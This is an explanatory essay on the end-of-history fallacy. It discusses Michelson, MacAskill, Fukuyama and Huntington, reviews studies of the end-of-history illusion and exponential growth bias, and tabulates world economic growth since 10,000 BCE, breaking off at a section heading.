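# The end-of-history fallacy: why people underestimate how much the world will change, and what that means for long-term forecasting

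## What the end-of-history fallacy is

The end-of-history fallacy is the error of treating the present state of the world, or its present rate of change, as final without a reason to think so. It does the most damage in forecasts that reach decades or centuries ahead, where people who commit it picture the future as the present with a few problems fixed. One example is a speech that the American physicist Albert Michelson gave in 1894 at the opening of a laboratory at the University of Chicago. He granted that it was never safe to say physics had no more marvels in store, but said that most of its grand principles seemed firmly established. He also repeated an eminent physicist's remark that the truths still to come lay in "the sixth place of decimals". Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays the following year. By 1905 Max Planck had introduced the quantum and Albert Einstein had published special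 relativity, which explained the puzzling result of an experiment Michelson had run in 1887.

Michelson's confidence in the principles he had in mind was reasonable. Physicists had tested them for generations, and engineers still use them. His mistake was to conclude, without an argument, that few others remained to be found. Chemists today are just as sure that nobody will discover a new element lighter than uranium, but they have a reason. An element's place in the periodic table is the number of protons in its nucleus, which is always a whole number, and known elements fill every place up to uranium's. Most disputes about whether someone has committed the fallacy are about how good their reason is.

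### Three claims

People can treat the present as final in three ways. The strongest is to believe that no large changes remain, as Michelson nearly did about physics. A milder one is to expect more change, but less than in the past, so that the upheavals of the last two centuries look like a transition from one stable state to another. The mildest is to assume that change will continue at today's pace.

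A forecast can predict large changes and still assume that the present pace of change will continue, an assumption that is easy to mistake for open-mindedness. Suppose a finance ministry plans on world output growing by 3% a year for a hundred years, to about nineteen times its present level. The ministry's economists evidently do not believe that large changes are over, or that future change will be smaller than past change, but they have still assumed that the present growth rate will last a century.

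That feature is recent. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill estimates that global growth was close to zero for humanity's first 290,000 years and around 0.1% a year in the agricultural era, and that it has exceeded 2% only in the last hundred years. An economy doubles in about 35 years at 2% growth and in about 700 years at 0.1%. Someone in 1500 who extended a rate of 0.1% would have expected the world economy to be about 65% larger by 2000, but the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates show that it grew more than a hundredfold.

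Even people who warn against the fallacy can slip into assuming that the world changes at a constant pace. An opinion column in Independent Australia urges readers to see the present as a passing moment. It says a time traveller from 2125 would find today's world as strange as people now find 1925, "if not more so". The comparison assumes that the next hundred years will bring about as much change as the last hundred. Only the words "if not more so" allow for the acceleration that the columnist asserts elsewhere.

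### MacAskill's version

MacAskill's essay *The beginning of history* (2022), published in *Foreign Affairs*, places the present near the start of human history. For every person alive today, he writes, ten have lived and died, and a thousand more will live if humanity lasts as long as the average mammal species. His book, which assumes a species lifespan of a million years and a constant population, estimates ten thousand future people for each person alive today. On either estimate, anyone who assumes today's institutions are humanity's final ones is judging from a small, early part of human history.

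A long future need not bring much change, though. By MacAskill's own numbers, people lived through 290,000 years in which the economy hardly grew. So he needs evidence of how much can change in a short time, and the book's example is a rich man in Britain in 1700. The man has the best food, medicine and luxuries of his day. But he may still die of smallpox, he will have any surgery without effective pain relief, and if he lives in London, he breathes air seventeen times as polluted as it is now. Suppose he imagines a wonderful future as a country where most people are as rich as he is. That might seem ambitious to him, but it leaves out electricity, anaesthesia, antibiotics and modern travel. MacAskill concludes that people who measure humanity's potential against "a fixed-up version of our present world" risk badly underestimating how good life could become.

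This is a claim about what is possible. MacAskill says he is not claiming that a wonderful future is likely, and he warns that the future could also be terrible, for example if a single totalitarian regime ruled the world. Someone who accepts the claim should take a wider range of futures seriously, but they still won't know which one will happen.

MacAskill reasons about morality in much the same way. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether people should suspect that modern Western values are mediocre or worse, if values depend as heavily on historical accident as MacAskill believes. "Absolutely," MacAskill answered, adding that if the Nazis had won the war, people would now be congratulating themselves on the moral progress that followed. An opinion piece in Public Square Magazine similarly claims that the eugenicists imagined later generations could fault them only for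 not going far enough. That is a sweeping claim about what many people thought, and MacAskill's point does not depend on it. Whoever had won would feel satisfied with the outcome, so the satisfaction people feel now is no evidence that moral change has ended.

MacAskill argues that economic growth at the modern rate can last for thousands of years at most. If world output grew by 2% a year, a little below the recent average, for ten thousand years, it would multiply by about 10⁸⁶. Fewer than 10⁶⁷ atoms lie within ten thousand light years of the Earth, so each atom would have to yield some 10¹⁹ times the output of today's entire world economy.

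The calculation rules out 2% growth continuing forever, but very little else. A century of such growth would multiply output by about seven, which strains no physical limit of this kind, and the calculation doesn't settle whether the rate will fall from here or rise first. It does show that the error can go in either direction, because a person who extends today's rate indefinitely can expect too much change as well as too little.

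MacAskill also does not think that change must go on forever. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) quotes his book's passage on the Hundred Schools of Thought, the age of rival philosophies in China before its first unification. He compares the culture of that age to molten glass, which can still be shaped. By the time of the Song dynasty, more than a thousand years later, the glass had set, and ideological change was possible but much harder. He thinks the whole world is molten now, and that advances in technology could end this period of diversity. Although he warns against assuming an end of history, he does not commit the fallacy by forecasting a possible one, because he names a cause and argues that it would be strong enough.

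### Fukuyama's thesis and Huntington's reply

Most people know the phrase "the end of history" from Francis Fukuyama's essay "The End of History?", which appeared in *The National Interest* in the summer of 1989. Fukuyama, a political theorist, was then working at the US State Department. Following the German philosopher Hegel, he used "history" to mean the long contest between rival ideas about how people should organise their societies. Fascism had been defeated in 1945, and communism was losing believers even in Moscow and Beijing. Fukuyama considered whether religion or nationalism could take their place. He judged that neither offered a system that would appeal to people everywhere, and that liberal democracy might therefore be "the final form of human government".

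Fukuyama did not expect events to stop. He divided the world into "historical" and "post-historical" societies and allowed that ethnic and sectarian wars might continue in parts of it, as MacAskill recounts in the paragraphs that RealClearHistory reprints. Critics still answered him with lists of wars and coups, and Mint's *The end of history as a guide?* rightly says that they missed his point. A war refutes his thesis only if one side is fighting for an idea of government that people in liberal democracies would come to prefer.

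Samuel Huntington, a political scientist at Harvard, made a better reply in the same magazine that autumn. He used the name "endism" for a spreading belief that bad things were coming to an end, whether the Cold War, war between developed states, or history itself. He argued that endists overrated the predictability of history and "the permanence of the moment", since current trends may stop and in the past usually have. They also underrated how weak and irrational human beings are, and how often people have wrecked good arrangements they had every reason to keep. He added that an ideology that has lost its followers can find new ones, and that a victorious ideology tends to split into factions that fight each other.

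Huntington's complaint about the permanence of the moment is close to a definition of the end-of-history fallacy. It fits many people who welcomed Fukuyama's essay in 1989 because the world around them looked settled. Fukuyama himself is a harder case, because he gave reasons for moving from "liberal democracy has no serious rival now" to "no serious rival will appear". Without them, he would have repeated Michelson's mistake. In *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), he argued that modern science pushes every country towards similar economies, because a state that falls behind in technology cannot defend itself. He also argued that people want others to recognise them as equals, and that liberal democracy satisfies this want. In his account, earlier systems divided people into masters and slaves, or lords and serfs, and the conflict between them eventually broke those systems. He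 thought liberal democracy had no such internal conflict and so had no need to turn into something else.

Every step of that argument can be false. People may want to be recognised as superiors and not as equals, or they may care more for nation or faith than Fukuyama supposed. A one-party state may prove able to run an advanced economy well. These are objections to his premises, and a critic has to support them with evidence about politics and human motives. Fukuyama also said what would defeat his argument, which he would have had no reason to do if he had merely assumed that the present was final. In 1999, looking back after ten years, he wrote that history could not end while natural science had no end, because biotechnology might alter the human nature on which his argument rested. He has kept returning to the problem. *The rebirth of history and the last man* (2026), a review by Ronald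 Bailey in Reason, describes a new book in which Fukuyama discusses transhumanism (the project of enhancing human beings by technology) and the urge to struggle.

In *History is Long and There's Nothing Special About Now*, the writer Freddie deBoer concedes that Fukuyama never said things would stop happening, but still rejects his thesis. He thinks all of human history counts against it, and suspects that people want to believe it out of a kind of intellectual selfishness. He may well be right about the motive, but people's motives for believing the thesis don't show whether it is true. The long record of fallen regimes shows only that earlier systems did not last, which Fukuyama accepted and tried to explain. DeBoer's appeal to history rightly puts the burden of proof on Fukuyama, but it doesn't settle whether he has met it.

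Two other uses of the name can cause confusion. In 2013, psychologists reported an "end-of-history illusion", in which people recall more change in themselves over the past decade than they predict for the next. The finding concerns a person's own character and tastes, and Independent Australia goes beyond it by applying the illusion to whole societies and their leaders. Seavey (2026), in *End-of-History Illusion and the Age of Crisis*, uses the same label for nearly the opposite, the habit in every generation of believing that it stands at history's turning point. People with that habit see the present as a break with everything before it, whereas the end-of-history fallacy is the expectation that no such break is coming.

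### When little change is the right forecast

A forecaster in 1970 who expected the ordinary airliner of 2020 to fly no faster than those already in service would have been right, even though the trend pointed to much higher speeds. Cruising speeds had risen from roughly 330 kilometres an hour for the Douglas DC-3 of the 1930s to roughly 900 for the jets of the 1960s, and another fifty years of growth at the same percentage rate would have taken them to several thousand. Instead, a new long-haul jet in 2020 cruised at about the speed of the Boeing 747, which entered service in 1970. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 until 2003, but only in small numbers, and no faster airliner replaced it.

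She also had good reasons. Engineers knew in 1970 that air resistance rises steeply as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, so going faster uses much more fuel, and that people on the ground object to sonic booms. The person extending the curve of rising speeds was the one who treated the present as permanent, by assuming that a rate of improvement would last when its causes were running out.

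Another forecaster might have made the same prediction in 1970 only because he could not imagine a different sort of aeroplane. He would have been just as right, but he would have committed the fallacy. The fallacy is to expect little change without a reason, whether or not the prediction comes true. A person can also have good reasons to expect little change and turn out to be wrong. To tell the two forecasters apart, one has to ask how they reached their prediction, and it helps to ask whether their reasoning would have worked in other cases. The argument that airliners will always fly at their current speed would have failed in 1935 and again in 1950.

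Sometimes the reason to expect something to last is that it has lasted so far, rather than a known mechanism that preserves it. MacAskill mentions in his book the Roman poet Horace, who boasted in 23 BC that he had built a monument more lasting than bronze. People still read him two thousand years later, and it looks safe to forecast that they will for another century. But his survival is weaker evidence than it seems for trusting such boasts, because we don't hear about the poets who made the same boast and were forgotten.

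Forecasters call these two kinds of reasoning the outside view and the inside view. A forecaster taking the outside view predicts from how often similar things have happened before. One taking the inside view predicts from the causes at work in the particular case, as the woman in 1970 did with drag and fuel. The outside view requires a reference class, the set of past cases with which the forecaster compares the present one, and the choice of class can greatly change the forecast. If the woman had used aircraft since the Wright brothers, she would have expected much higher speeds. With steamships and railway trains, whose ordinary speeds had levelled off after a long climb, she would have correctly expected aircraft speeds to level off too.

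Neither view protects a forecaster from the fallacy. In a 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill described how he had once used the outside view to conclude that, because progress had been very stable over the last hundred years, people should expect the broad trend to continue. He reasoned this way in the same period that he wrote *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020), which denied that the present is history's most decisive period. A century of steady progress was a real reason for his expectation, but it holds only if the reference class is the last hundred years. Over the last ten thousand years, the growth rate itself has changed enormously.

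He has since moved towards the inside view, citing the start of the coronavirus pandemic as an example. In January and February 2020, a forecaster who took the exponential growth in infections seriously could see that ordinary life was about to be disrupted, while one who relied on how the world usually runs could not. He says the inside view also did better on vaccines, solar power and progress in AI. He admits that he tracked these comparisons only informally, which he regrets, and someone who picks cases after the fact can easily remember the ones that favour his view. He also notes that superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, tend to reason from stable trends and do not share many of his present views. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, gave the standard argument for their caution, which is that people talk themselves into things with plausible arguments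 that turn out to be wrong.

Artificial intelligence did the most to change MacAskill's view. He now thinks it could compress a century of technological development into a decade. Researchers use the term transformative AI for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A forecaster who uses only the last hundred years as a reference class excludes every change of that size, and so gives transformative AI almost no chance before considering any evidence about AI. Using all of human history adds two such revolutions, which are enough to show that they happen but far too few to predict when to expect another.

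## The psychological evidence that people expect too little change

Psychologists have found two ways in which people expect too little change. People predict less change in their own lives over the next ten years than people ten years older remember from the past ten. And when people continue a series of numbers that grows by a constant percentage, their estimates are usually far too low. It takes a further argument to get from these findings to the end-of-history fallacy, because neither is about the future of the world.

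### The 2013 study

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, reported six studies of more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68. They recruited nearly all of them through the website of a French television programme about happiness, and about four in five were women. In the largest study, 7,519 people rated their own personality on a short standard questionnaire covering conscientiousness, agreeableness, emotional stability, openness to experience and extraversion. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be "reporters", who filled in the questionnaire again as they would have done ten years earlier, or "predictors", who filled it in as they thought they would ten years later.

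In an example with invented ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, a woman of 18 expects to be one point more conscientious and one point more agreeable at 28, with no change in the other three traits. Her predicted changes average 0.4 points. A man of 28 remembers being two points less conscientious, one point less agreeable, one point less stable and one point more outgoing at 18, with no change in the fifth trait. His recalled changes average 1.0 points, which is 0.6 more than hers. Only the size of a change counts, so becoming less outgoing adds as much to his score as becoming more agreeable. The study compared the predictions of 66 people aged 18 with the recollections of 98 people aged 28 in this way. It did the same for ages 19 and 29, and so on up to 58 and 68, for a total of 41 pairs.

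Personality settles with age, so a young adult who compares her last ten years with her next ten may be right to expect less change. The researchers addressed this by comparing the change that 18-year-olds predicted with the change that 28-year-olds reported, so that both groups described the years from 18 to 28. But the groups described different periods of history, because the researchers collected their data in late 2011 and early 2012. People reporting past change looked back to about 2001, while those predicting change looked ahead to about 2021. The comparison shows an error only if the younger group will change about as much as the older group did.

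Across the whole age range, people looking forwards expected less change in their personalities than people looking backwards recalled. The gap was about as large among older people as among the young. It was also modest, since whether a person was looking forwards or backwards accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the answers.

Quoidbach and his co-authors found the same pattern when they asked 2,717 people how important ten values, including security, success and hedonism, were to them. They found it again when they asked 7,130 people to name their best friend and their favourite music, food, hobby and kind of holiday. These participants then said whether each had been the same ten years earlier, or would be the same ten years later. For both values and preferences, the gap shrank with age but remained among the oldest participants.

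The last study estimated the size of the mistake in dollars. Some of its 170 participants named their favourite band and said how much they would pay today to see it perform in ten years. Others named their favourite band from ten years ago and said how much they would pay to see it in the coming week. The first group would pay $129 on average, 61% more than the second group's $80. If people lose interest in their old favourites, those who would pay $129 for a concert ten years away would be paying too much.

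### Errors of memory and errors of prediction

People may recall more change than they predict because they underestimate how much they will change, or because they foresee their futures quite well but exaggerate how much they changed in the past. There is some reason to suspect the second explanation, because people like to think they have improved, and criticizing their former selves is an easy way to do that.

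Quoidbach and colleagues answered with data from the Midlife in the United States survey (MIDUS), which had tested the personalities of 3,808 adults in 1995–96 and again in 2004–06. The two sets of scores agreed at 0.52, on a measure where 1 would mean no change. In Quoidbach's own sample, people's present scores agreed with their recalled scores at 0.51 and with their predicted scores at 0.65. Recalled change was therefore almost exactly as large as the measured change in MIDUS, and predicted change was clearly smaller.

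The comparison is useful but less exact than those figures make it look. The psychology writer Jarrett (2013) pointed out in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that the two samples filled in different questionnaires. People also give slightly different answers when they take the same test twice in one month, even though their personalities have not changed. The American figure includes this noise because the two tests were about ten years apart, whereas people in the 2013 study gave both ratings in one sitting. Real change was probably smaller than 0.52 implies, in which case people's predictions were more accurate than they seem and their memories less accurate.

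The questions about preferences are less vulnerable to faulty memory. Someone may misremember how outgoing she was at 25, but she is unlikely to misremember who her best friend was. Jarrett objects that the researchers cited no evidence that people remember their old tastes accurately. That objection is fair for food and holidays but weaker for friends.

He also raised an objection that matters for every kind of forecast. Suppose a man is sure that he will be either more or less outgoing in ten years, but doesn't know which. If he has to give one number, his best answer is his present score, which looks like a prediction that he won't change. The researchers had anticipated something like this and had asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", without asking in what direction. The gap appeared again. This is the best reply available, though the question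 was vaguer.

The concert prices are the weakest part of the paper. The sample was small, and Jarrett notes that people looking back know things about their old favourites that nobody can yet know about a current one. They may have disliked the band's later albums or already seen it several times. A low price for an old favourite may reflect this knowledge rather than a change of taste.

### Following the same people

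The direct way to test whether people expect too little change is to ask them what they expect, wait ten years, and ask them how things turned out. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, could do this for one question because MIDUS had by then surveyed its participants a third time. They used the answers of 2,390 adults who had rated their lives from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible) in all three rounds, which were about nine years apart. In the second round, these adults had also predicted their rating ten years later.

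Average life satisfaction hardly changed, going from 7.91 to 7.98 and then 7.94, while the average prediction for the future had been 8.20. Younger and middle-aged people expected more improvement than they got, and older people expected a decline that did not happen. Lachman, Röcke, Rosnick and colleagues (2008) had found much the same in *Realism and Illusion in Americans' Temporal Views of Their Life Satisfaction*, which covered 3,793 adults over two rounds.

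Harris and Busseri also counted how many people had predicted the right amount of change, whatever its direction. They classed 37.7% as accurate, while 26.4% had expected too much change and 35.9% too little. They concluded that, contrary to the illusion, most people "either were accurate or anticipated too much change". Those two groups do add up to 64%, but grouping the accurate people with those who expected too little change gives 74%. Among the people who were wrong, more had expected too little change than too much, which is consistent with the illusion.

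In *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) replied that average life satisfaction can stay the same while every individual's changes. Suppose one woman rates her life at 5, expects 6 and reaches 8, while another rates hers at 7, expects 8 and falls to 4. Their predictions average 7, but their actual average starts and ends at 6, so as a pair they expected too much change. Yet each woman's rating changed by three points when she had expected it to change by one. When the psychologists reanalysed the survey by the size of each person's change, they found that people's ratings had changed by about 0.15 points more than they predicted. The gap appeared among people from their early forties to their early seventies.

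In *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, Busseri and Harris (2020) replied that the direction of change matters as well as its size. They repeated the calculation on their own sample and got nearly the same result, with people's ratings moving by 0.97 points on average against a predicted 0.82. When they took direction into account, people had expected about a quarter of a point too much improvement. They also denied relying only on averages, since their original paper had counted individuals too.

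Both sets of results can be true together, and the arithmetic suggests that they are. People in this survey were too optimistic about where their lives were going, and they slightly underestimated how much their satisfaction would change. The second result is less secure. A person whose satisfaction never changes may still answer 7 in one round and 8 in the next, depending on the day. When researchers measure change without regard to direction, they count this random variation as real change, and a gap of 0.15 on an eleven-point scale is small enough for it to produce. Random variation cannot so easily explain the excess optimism, because upward and downward errors cancel out in an average.

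The age pattern also fits the original account poorly. In the 2013 data, the gap in values and preferences was widest among the young, but in the life satisfaction data, people in their thirties expected slightly more change than they went on to experience.

### Other countries and other traits

The illusion may vary by culture, which would count against explaining it as a basic limit on human foresight. Guo and Spina (2019), in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, gave the personality questionnaire to 76 students at a British university and 99 at a university in Macau. On a seven-point scale, the British students recalled an average change of 1.75 over the past ten years and expected 1.05 over the next ten. The Chinese students recalled 1.20 and expected 1.17.

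The two groups expected about the same amount of change, but the British students remembered more. Doubts about the 2013 study also began with remembered change. Students of about twenty were thinking back to when they were about ten, so the gap among the British students might only show that children grow up. But the Chinese students had grown up too, and they showed no gap. Guo and Spina's explanation, which their later studies supported, is that the past feels closer to people in China, and that people assume little can change in what feels like a short time. When the researchers asked directly how much the students' values would change, however, the British students did expect less change than the Chinese students, at 3.83 against 4.67 out of 7.

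Haas and Omura (2021), in *Cultural Differences in Susceptibility to the End of History Illusion*, compared large national surveys from the United States and Japan. They found the gap in both countries, but for life satisfaction it was about half as large in Japan (0.16 points) as in the United States (0.34). The size of the gap also differed between the two countries for family relationships and work, but not for money or health.

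How much change people expect also varies by trait. Gutral, Cypryańska and Nezlek (2022), in *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, asked 140 students aged 18 to 40 how they had changed over the past ten years or would change over the next ten. On average, the students recalled becoming more outgoing and more open to new experiences, and expected little further change in either. But they recalled a rise in self-discipline of only a quarter of a point and expected a rise of about a point. They also expected to become much calmer. People do tend to become more self-disciplined and calmer in early adulthood, and the students seem to have based their predictions on what they knew about how people usually change with age.

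These averages don't contradict the 2013 result, because they take account of the direction of change. The students' memories of their past self-discipline varied more widely than their predictions did, but large remembered gains and losses partly cancelled out. Still, people who expect to become calmer and better organised by 35 clearly don't believe they have finished changing.

### Exponential growth bias

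The other main finding is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how large a quantity becomes when it grows by a constant percentage. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) demonstrated it in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* by showing people series of rising numbers, or graphs of them, and asking them to estimate a later value by intuition.

A pollution index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years is multiplying by about 2.7 each year. Someone who adds the last year's rise of 93 for each of the next five years would predict 613. If the index keeps multiplying by 2.7, it will reach about 22,000, 36 times as much. People in Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiments could do nearly as badly. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to answer with less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not improve their answers,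 and neither did everyday experience with things that grow. In a 1978 follow-up, Wagenaar and Timmers found that people did no better when they saw more points of the series.

When growth is slow, the bias takes a long time to show. The finance ministry in the previous section expected world output to grow by 3% a year. Over ten years, a straight line at that rate gives a rise of 30%, while compounding gives 34%. Over a hundred years, the straight line gives four times today's output, while compounding gives about nineteen times. A person can misjudge compound growth all her life without noticing, unless she has to forecast very far ahead or forecast something that grows very fast.

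Later researchers paid people for correct answers, in case the early participants had not tried. Levy and Tasoff did this with a representative sample of Americans in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016). They estimated that about a third ignored compounding altogether, as if interest never earned interest. People with a stronger bias had also built up less wealth.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, this bias could lead to deaths. If 1,000 people have caught a virus and the number doubles every three days, just over a million will have caught it after 30 days. If it instead rises by 1,000 every three days, the total will be 11,000. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies run in the United States in late March 2020. Participants perceived the spread as closer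 to a straight line than it was, and those warned about the bias gave higher estimates and became more willing to support social distancing. This conflicts with the failure of instruction in 1975. The most likely reason is that a warning can move people's estimates in the right direction without making them accurate. Wording also matters. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020), participants made smaller errors when they read how long cases took to double than when they read the daily growth rate.

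This finding has the firmest support of any here, because each question has a correct answer and the errors are huge. But those answers are correct only if growth continues, as the experimenter assumes. Real epidemics slow down as people fall ill, recover or stay at home, so someone who guesses low because she miscalculates the growth may end up closer to the true figure than someone who extends the curve correctly.

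People who calculate compound growth correctly can still commit the end-of-history fallacy, as the ministry's economists did. Exponential growth bias explains why people underestimate the results of a trend they already accept, but not why they fail to expect a new one.

### Proposed causes

Quoidbach and colleagues said their data could not show what causes the illusion, but they suggested two possibilities. One is that people are pleased with themselves. Most of us think our characters are attractive and our tastes are good, and we like to believe we know ourselves, so we don't welcome the idea of becoming someone else. Jarrett objects that many people are full of self-doubt. This may support the explanation, because if it is right, those people should show less of the illusion. In Haas and Omura's surveys, people with higher self-esteem did show a larger gap, and differences in self-esteem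 explained part of the difference between Americans and Japanese.

The other suggestion is that people find it harder to imagine changes than to remember them, and may take the difficulty of picturing a change as a sign that it is unlikely. Psychologists have good evidence that people reason this way in other settings. In a 1991 experiment by Schwarz and colleagues, some participants recalled six occasions on which they had been assertive and others recalled twelve. Those who recalled twelve rated themselves as less assertive, because finding that many examples had been hard.

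Anchoring on the present is another possible explanation. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) report spinning a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asking people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. People start from whatever number is in front of them and adjust too little. People picturing the world in 2060 presumably start from today's world, and may also adjust too little. But anchoring alone doesn't explain the 2013 result. People who recall the past also start from the present, so they should underestimate past change as well. Anchoring could explain the gap between recalled and predicted change only if people correct for the starting point when they remember but not when they imagine, so the explanation again depends on the difficulty of imagining.

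People may also expect too little change because a lifetime is too short to show them how much the world can change. Someone who turned sixty this year in a rich country has seen computers and the internet arrive, but has never seen economic growth speed up as it did in the industrial revolution. Her experience makes it sensible to expect more of the same, and she would need history books to correct that expectation. Psychologists can hardly test this explanation in a laboratory, because they can't compare her with people who have lived for centuries.

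### From persons to societies

People who use the 2013 study as evidence about history argue by analogy. They say that individuals underestimate how much they will change because they cannot picture a future unlike the present. They add that the future of society is at least as hard to picture, and conclude that people must underestimate social change too.

Even if the illusion is real for individuals, despite the doubts about memory and noise, it seems to weaken when people think about somebody else. *Forever young* (2024) found the illusion in 256 children aged 4 to 11, but not in another 83 who answered questions about other people. Adults show a similar difference. In *You'll change more than I will* (2016), Renoult and colleagues asked young people which things, from chart music to bridge, they and a typical person of their age would enjoy at seventy. The participants expected the other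 person's tastes to change more than their own. They did expect that person to like youthful things more than today's seventy-year-olds do, which may be a trace of the same error or a correct forecast, since many people of seventy now listen to rock music and few did in 1970. If the illusion shrinks when people think about one other person, it is hard to assume that it returns at full strength when they think about a whole country.

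Satisfaction with oneself is unlikely to explain errors about society, because people often think badly of society. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) found that people consistently think others today are less kind and honest than people used to be. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes this finding as well established, and Transparent Replications' *Report #10* (2024) repeated one of the paper's studies with the same result.

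The difficulty of imagining change carries over to societies much better, and may even be greater for them. The students in the study by Gutral and colleagues could base their expectations on the older people they see every day. Nobody can look at a future world in the same way, though people in a poor country can look at a rich one to see what may be coming. People in the richest countries have no such example, and neither did the rich man in the Britain of 1700 whom MacAskill describes.

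The research on moral decline also undermines the method used in 2013, which inferred error from the fact that people expected less change than others remembered. That inference works only if the memories are roughly right. Mastroianni and Gilbert call the decline an illusion because they found no sign that people had become less moral. If people can remember a large social change that never happened, a gap between remembered and expected social change would not show that the expectation was too low. Researchers would need an independent measure of how much society had changed, and they would have to choose which one to use, since incomes, laws and manners do not change together.

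A society and the characters of its members can also change independently of each other. In the American survey, average life satisfaction stayed almost level for two decades while individual ratings rose and fell, so someone could have correctly predicted a steady national average while badly misjudging her own future. A Londoner in 1900 could have foreseen exactly how patient and how religious she would be in 1930 without having any idea that people would by then be flying to Paris for the weekend.

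Exponential growth bias is easier to apply to societies than the end-of-history illusion, because it concerns how people estimate quantities rather than how they see themselves. Populations, incomes and telephone ownership can all grow by a steady percentage each year for decades, and people who project them in a straight line will guess too low. The bias applies only to social changes that can be measured and that keep growing at a steady rate.

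It would be better to ask people directly how much they think society will change, but researchers have rarely done so. In *Folk theory of social change*, Kashima and colleagues (2009) asked people to describe society in the past, present and future. Participants shared a belief that society moves steadily from traditional to modern life, and that this makes people more capable and less warm. They expected the movement to continue, so they did expect further change, though of a familiar kind. In *U.S. Views of Technology and the Future* (2014), the Pew Research Center asked Americans what science would achieve within fifty years. Eighty-one per cent expected doctors to have organs grown to order in a laboratory, 39% expected scientists to be able to teleport objects, and a third expected people to be living in long-term colonies on other planets. Most of those fifty years are still to come,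 but the 39% who expected teleportation seem able to imagine a future unlike the present.

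## How the rate of economic growth has changed

Economists have estimated world output, the value of all the goods and services people produce in a year, as far back as the Stone Age. Population is the only other measure of society that goes back so far. We can use this record to test one form of the end-of-history fallacy. If today's growth rate is a safe guide to the distant future, people in earlier centuries should have been able to make good forecasts from the growth rate of their own time.

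### World output since the Stone Age

The figures below are in 1990 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. Angus Maddison estimated the levels from the year 1 to 1973. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) gives the level for 2019 and a starting point of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, based on four million people living on $400 a year, Maddison's estimate of bare subsistence. The growth rates and doubling times are calculated from the levels.

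| Period | Output at the end | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | $105 billion | 0.04% | 1,700 years |
| 1 to 1000 | $121 billion | 0.01% | 4,900 years |
| 1000 to 1500 | $248 billion | 0.14% | 480 years |
| 1500 to 1700 | $371 billion | 0.20% | 340 years |
| 1700 to 1820 | $694 billion | 0.5% | 130 years |
| 1820 to 1870 | $1.1 trillion | 0.9% | 74 years |
| 1870 to 1913 | $2.7 trillion | 2.1% | 33 years |
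| 1913 to 1950 | $5.3 trillion | 1.8% | 38 years |
| 1950 to 1973 | $16 trillion | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 1973 to 2019 | $74 trillion | 3.4% | 21 years |

Growth was even slower before farming. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* (Newberry 2023), a data review for MacAskill's book, finds essentially no sustained population growth among hunter-gatherers, growth of about 0.1% a year among farmers, and about 1% a year since the industrial revolution.

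The older figures are mostly educated guesses. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose 1978 population atlas underlies most later series, based their estimate for the time before farming partly on how densely gorillas live today. Later compilers adjusted the atlas and one another's work, so the agreement between their series is weak evidence that they are accurate. HYDE, the database that Newberry considers the best, gives margins of error for world population of 10% in 1800, 25% in 1700, 75% in the year 1 and 95% in 10,000 BCE.

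Output is harder to estimate than population because it also requires an estimate of incomes. The economist Brad De Long measured the relationship between income per head and population growth after 1820 and assumed that the same relationship held in earlier times. Estimates of ancient output are therefore based largely on estimates of ancient population.

Errors of this size can greatly change estimates of ancient growth rates. If output in the year 1 was half of Maddison's figure, growth over the next thousand years was 0.08% a year rather than 0.01%. But the errors are too small to have concealed growth near the modern rate. At 2% a year, output would grow about 400 million-fold in a thousand years, and nobody thinks the ancient figures are wrong by that much.

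According to the economic historian George Grantham, nine thousand years of farming fed more people but left the average person little richer, and possibly poorer. Sustained growth in income per person began only with industry.

### A forecaster in 1700

According to Maddison's figures, world output grew by 0.2% a year over the two centuries before 1700. A forecaster in 1700 who knew that rate and expected it to continue would have predicted world output of about $700 billion in 2019. The actual figure was $73.6 trillion, more than a hundred times as much.

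She would have underestimated population by a factor of nearly eight and average income by a factor of nearly fourteen. World population had grown by about 0.16% a year since 1500. At that rate, it would have risen from 600 million to a billion by 2019, but it reached 7.7 billion. Her forecast implies an average income of about $700 a year, but the actual average was about $9,600.

Her forecast would have been far too low even with better data. If output in 1700 was a quarter higher than Maddison estimated, and his figure for 1500 was right, growth between those dates was 0.31% a year. She would then have forecast about $1.3 trillion, but the actual figure was nearly sixty times as large.

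In 1696 the English statistician Gregory King estimated that England had about 5.5 million people and that its population would probably take about 600 years to double. It had passed eleven million by the census of 1821.

King and the imaginary forecaster had reason for their forecasts, since nothing in the previous two thousand years suggested that growth could be much faster. Some causes of the change already existed. Thomas Savery had patented a steam-powered pump for draining mines in 1698, but nobody could have worked out from the pump what the world would produce in 2019. A forecaster in 1700 could still have recognized that she was extending a trend without knowing what kept it steady, and she could have given a much wider range.

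### Hanson's growth modes

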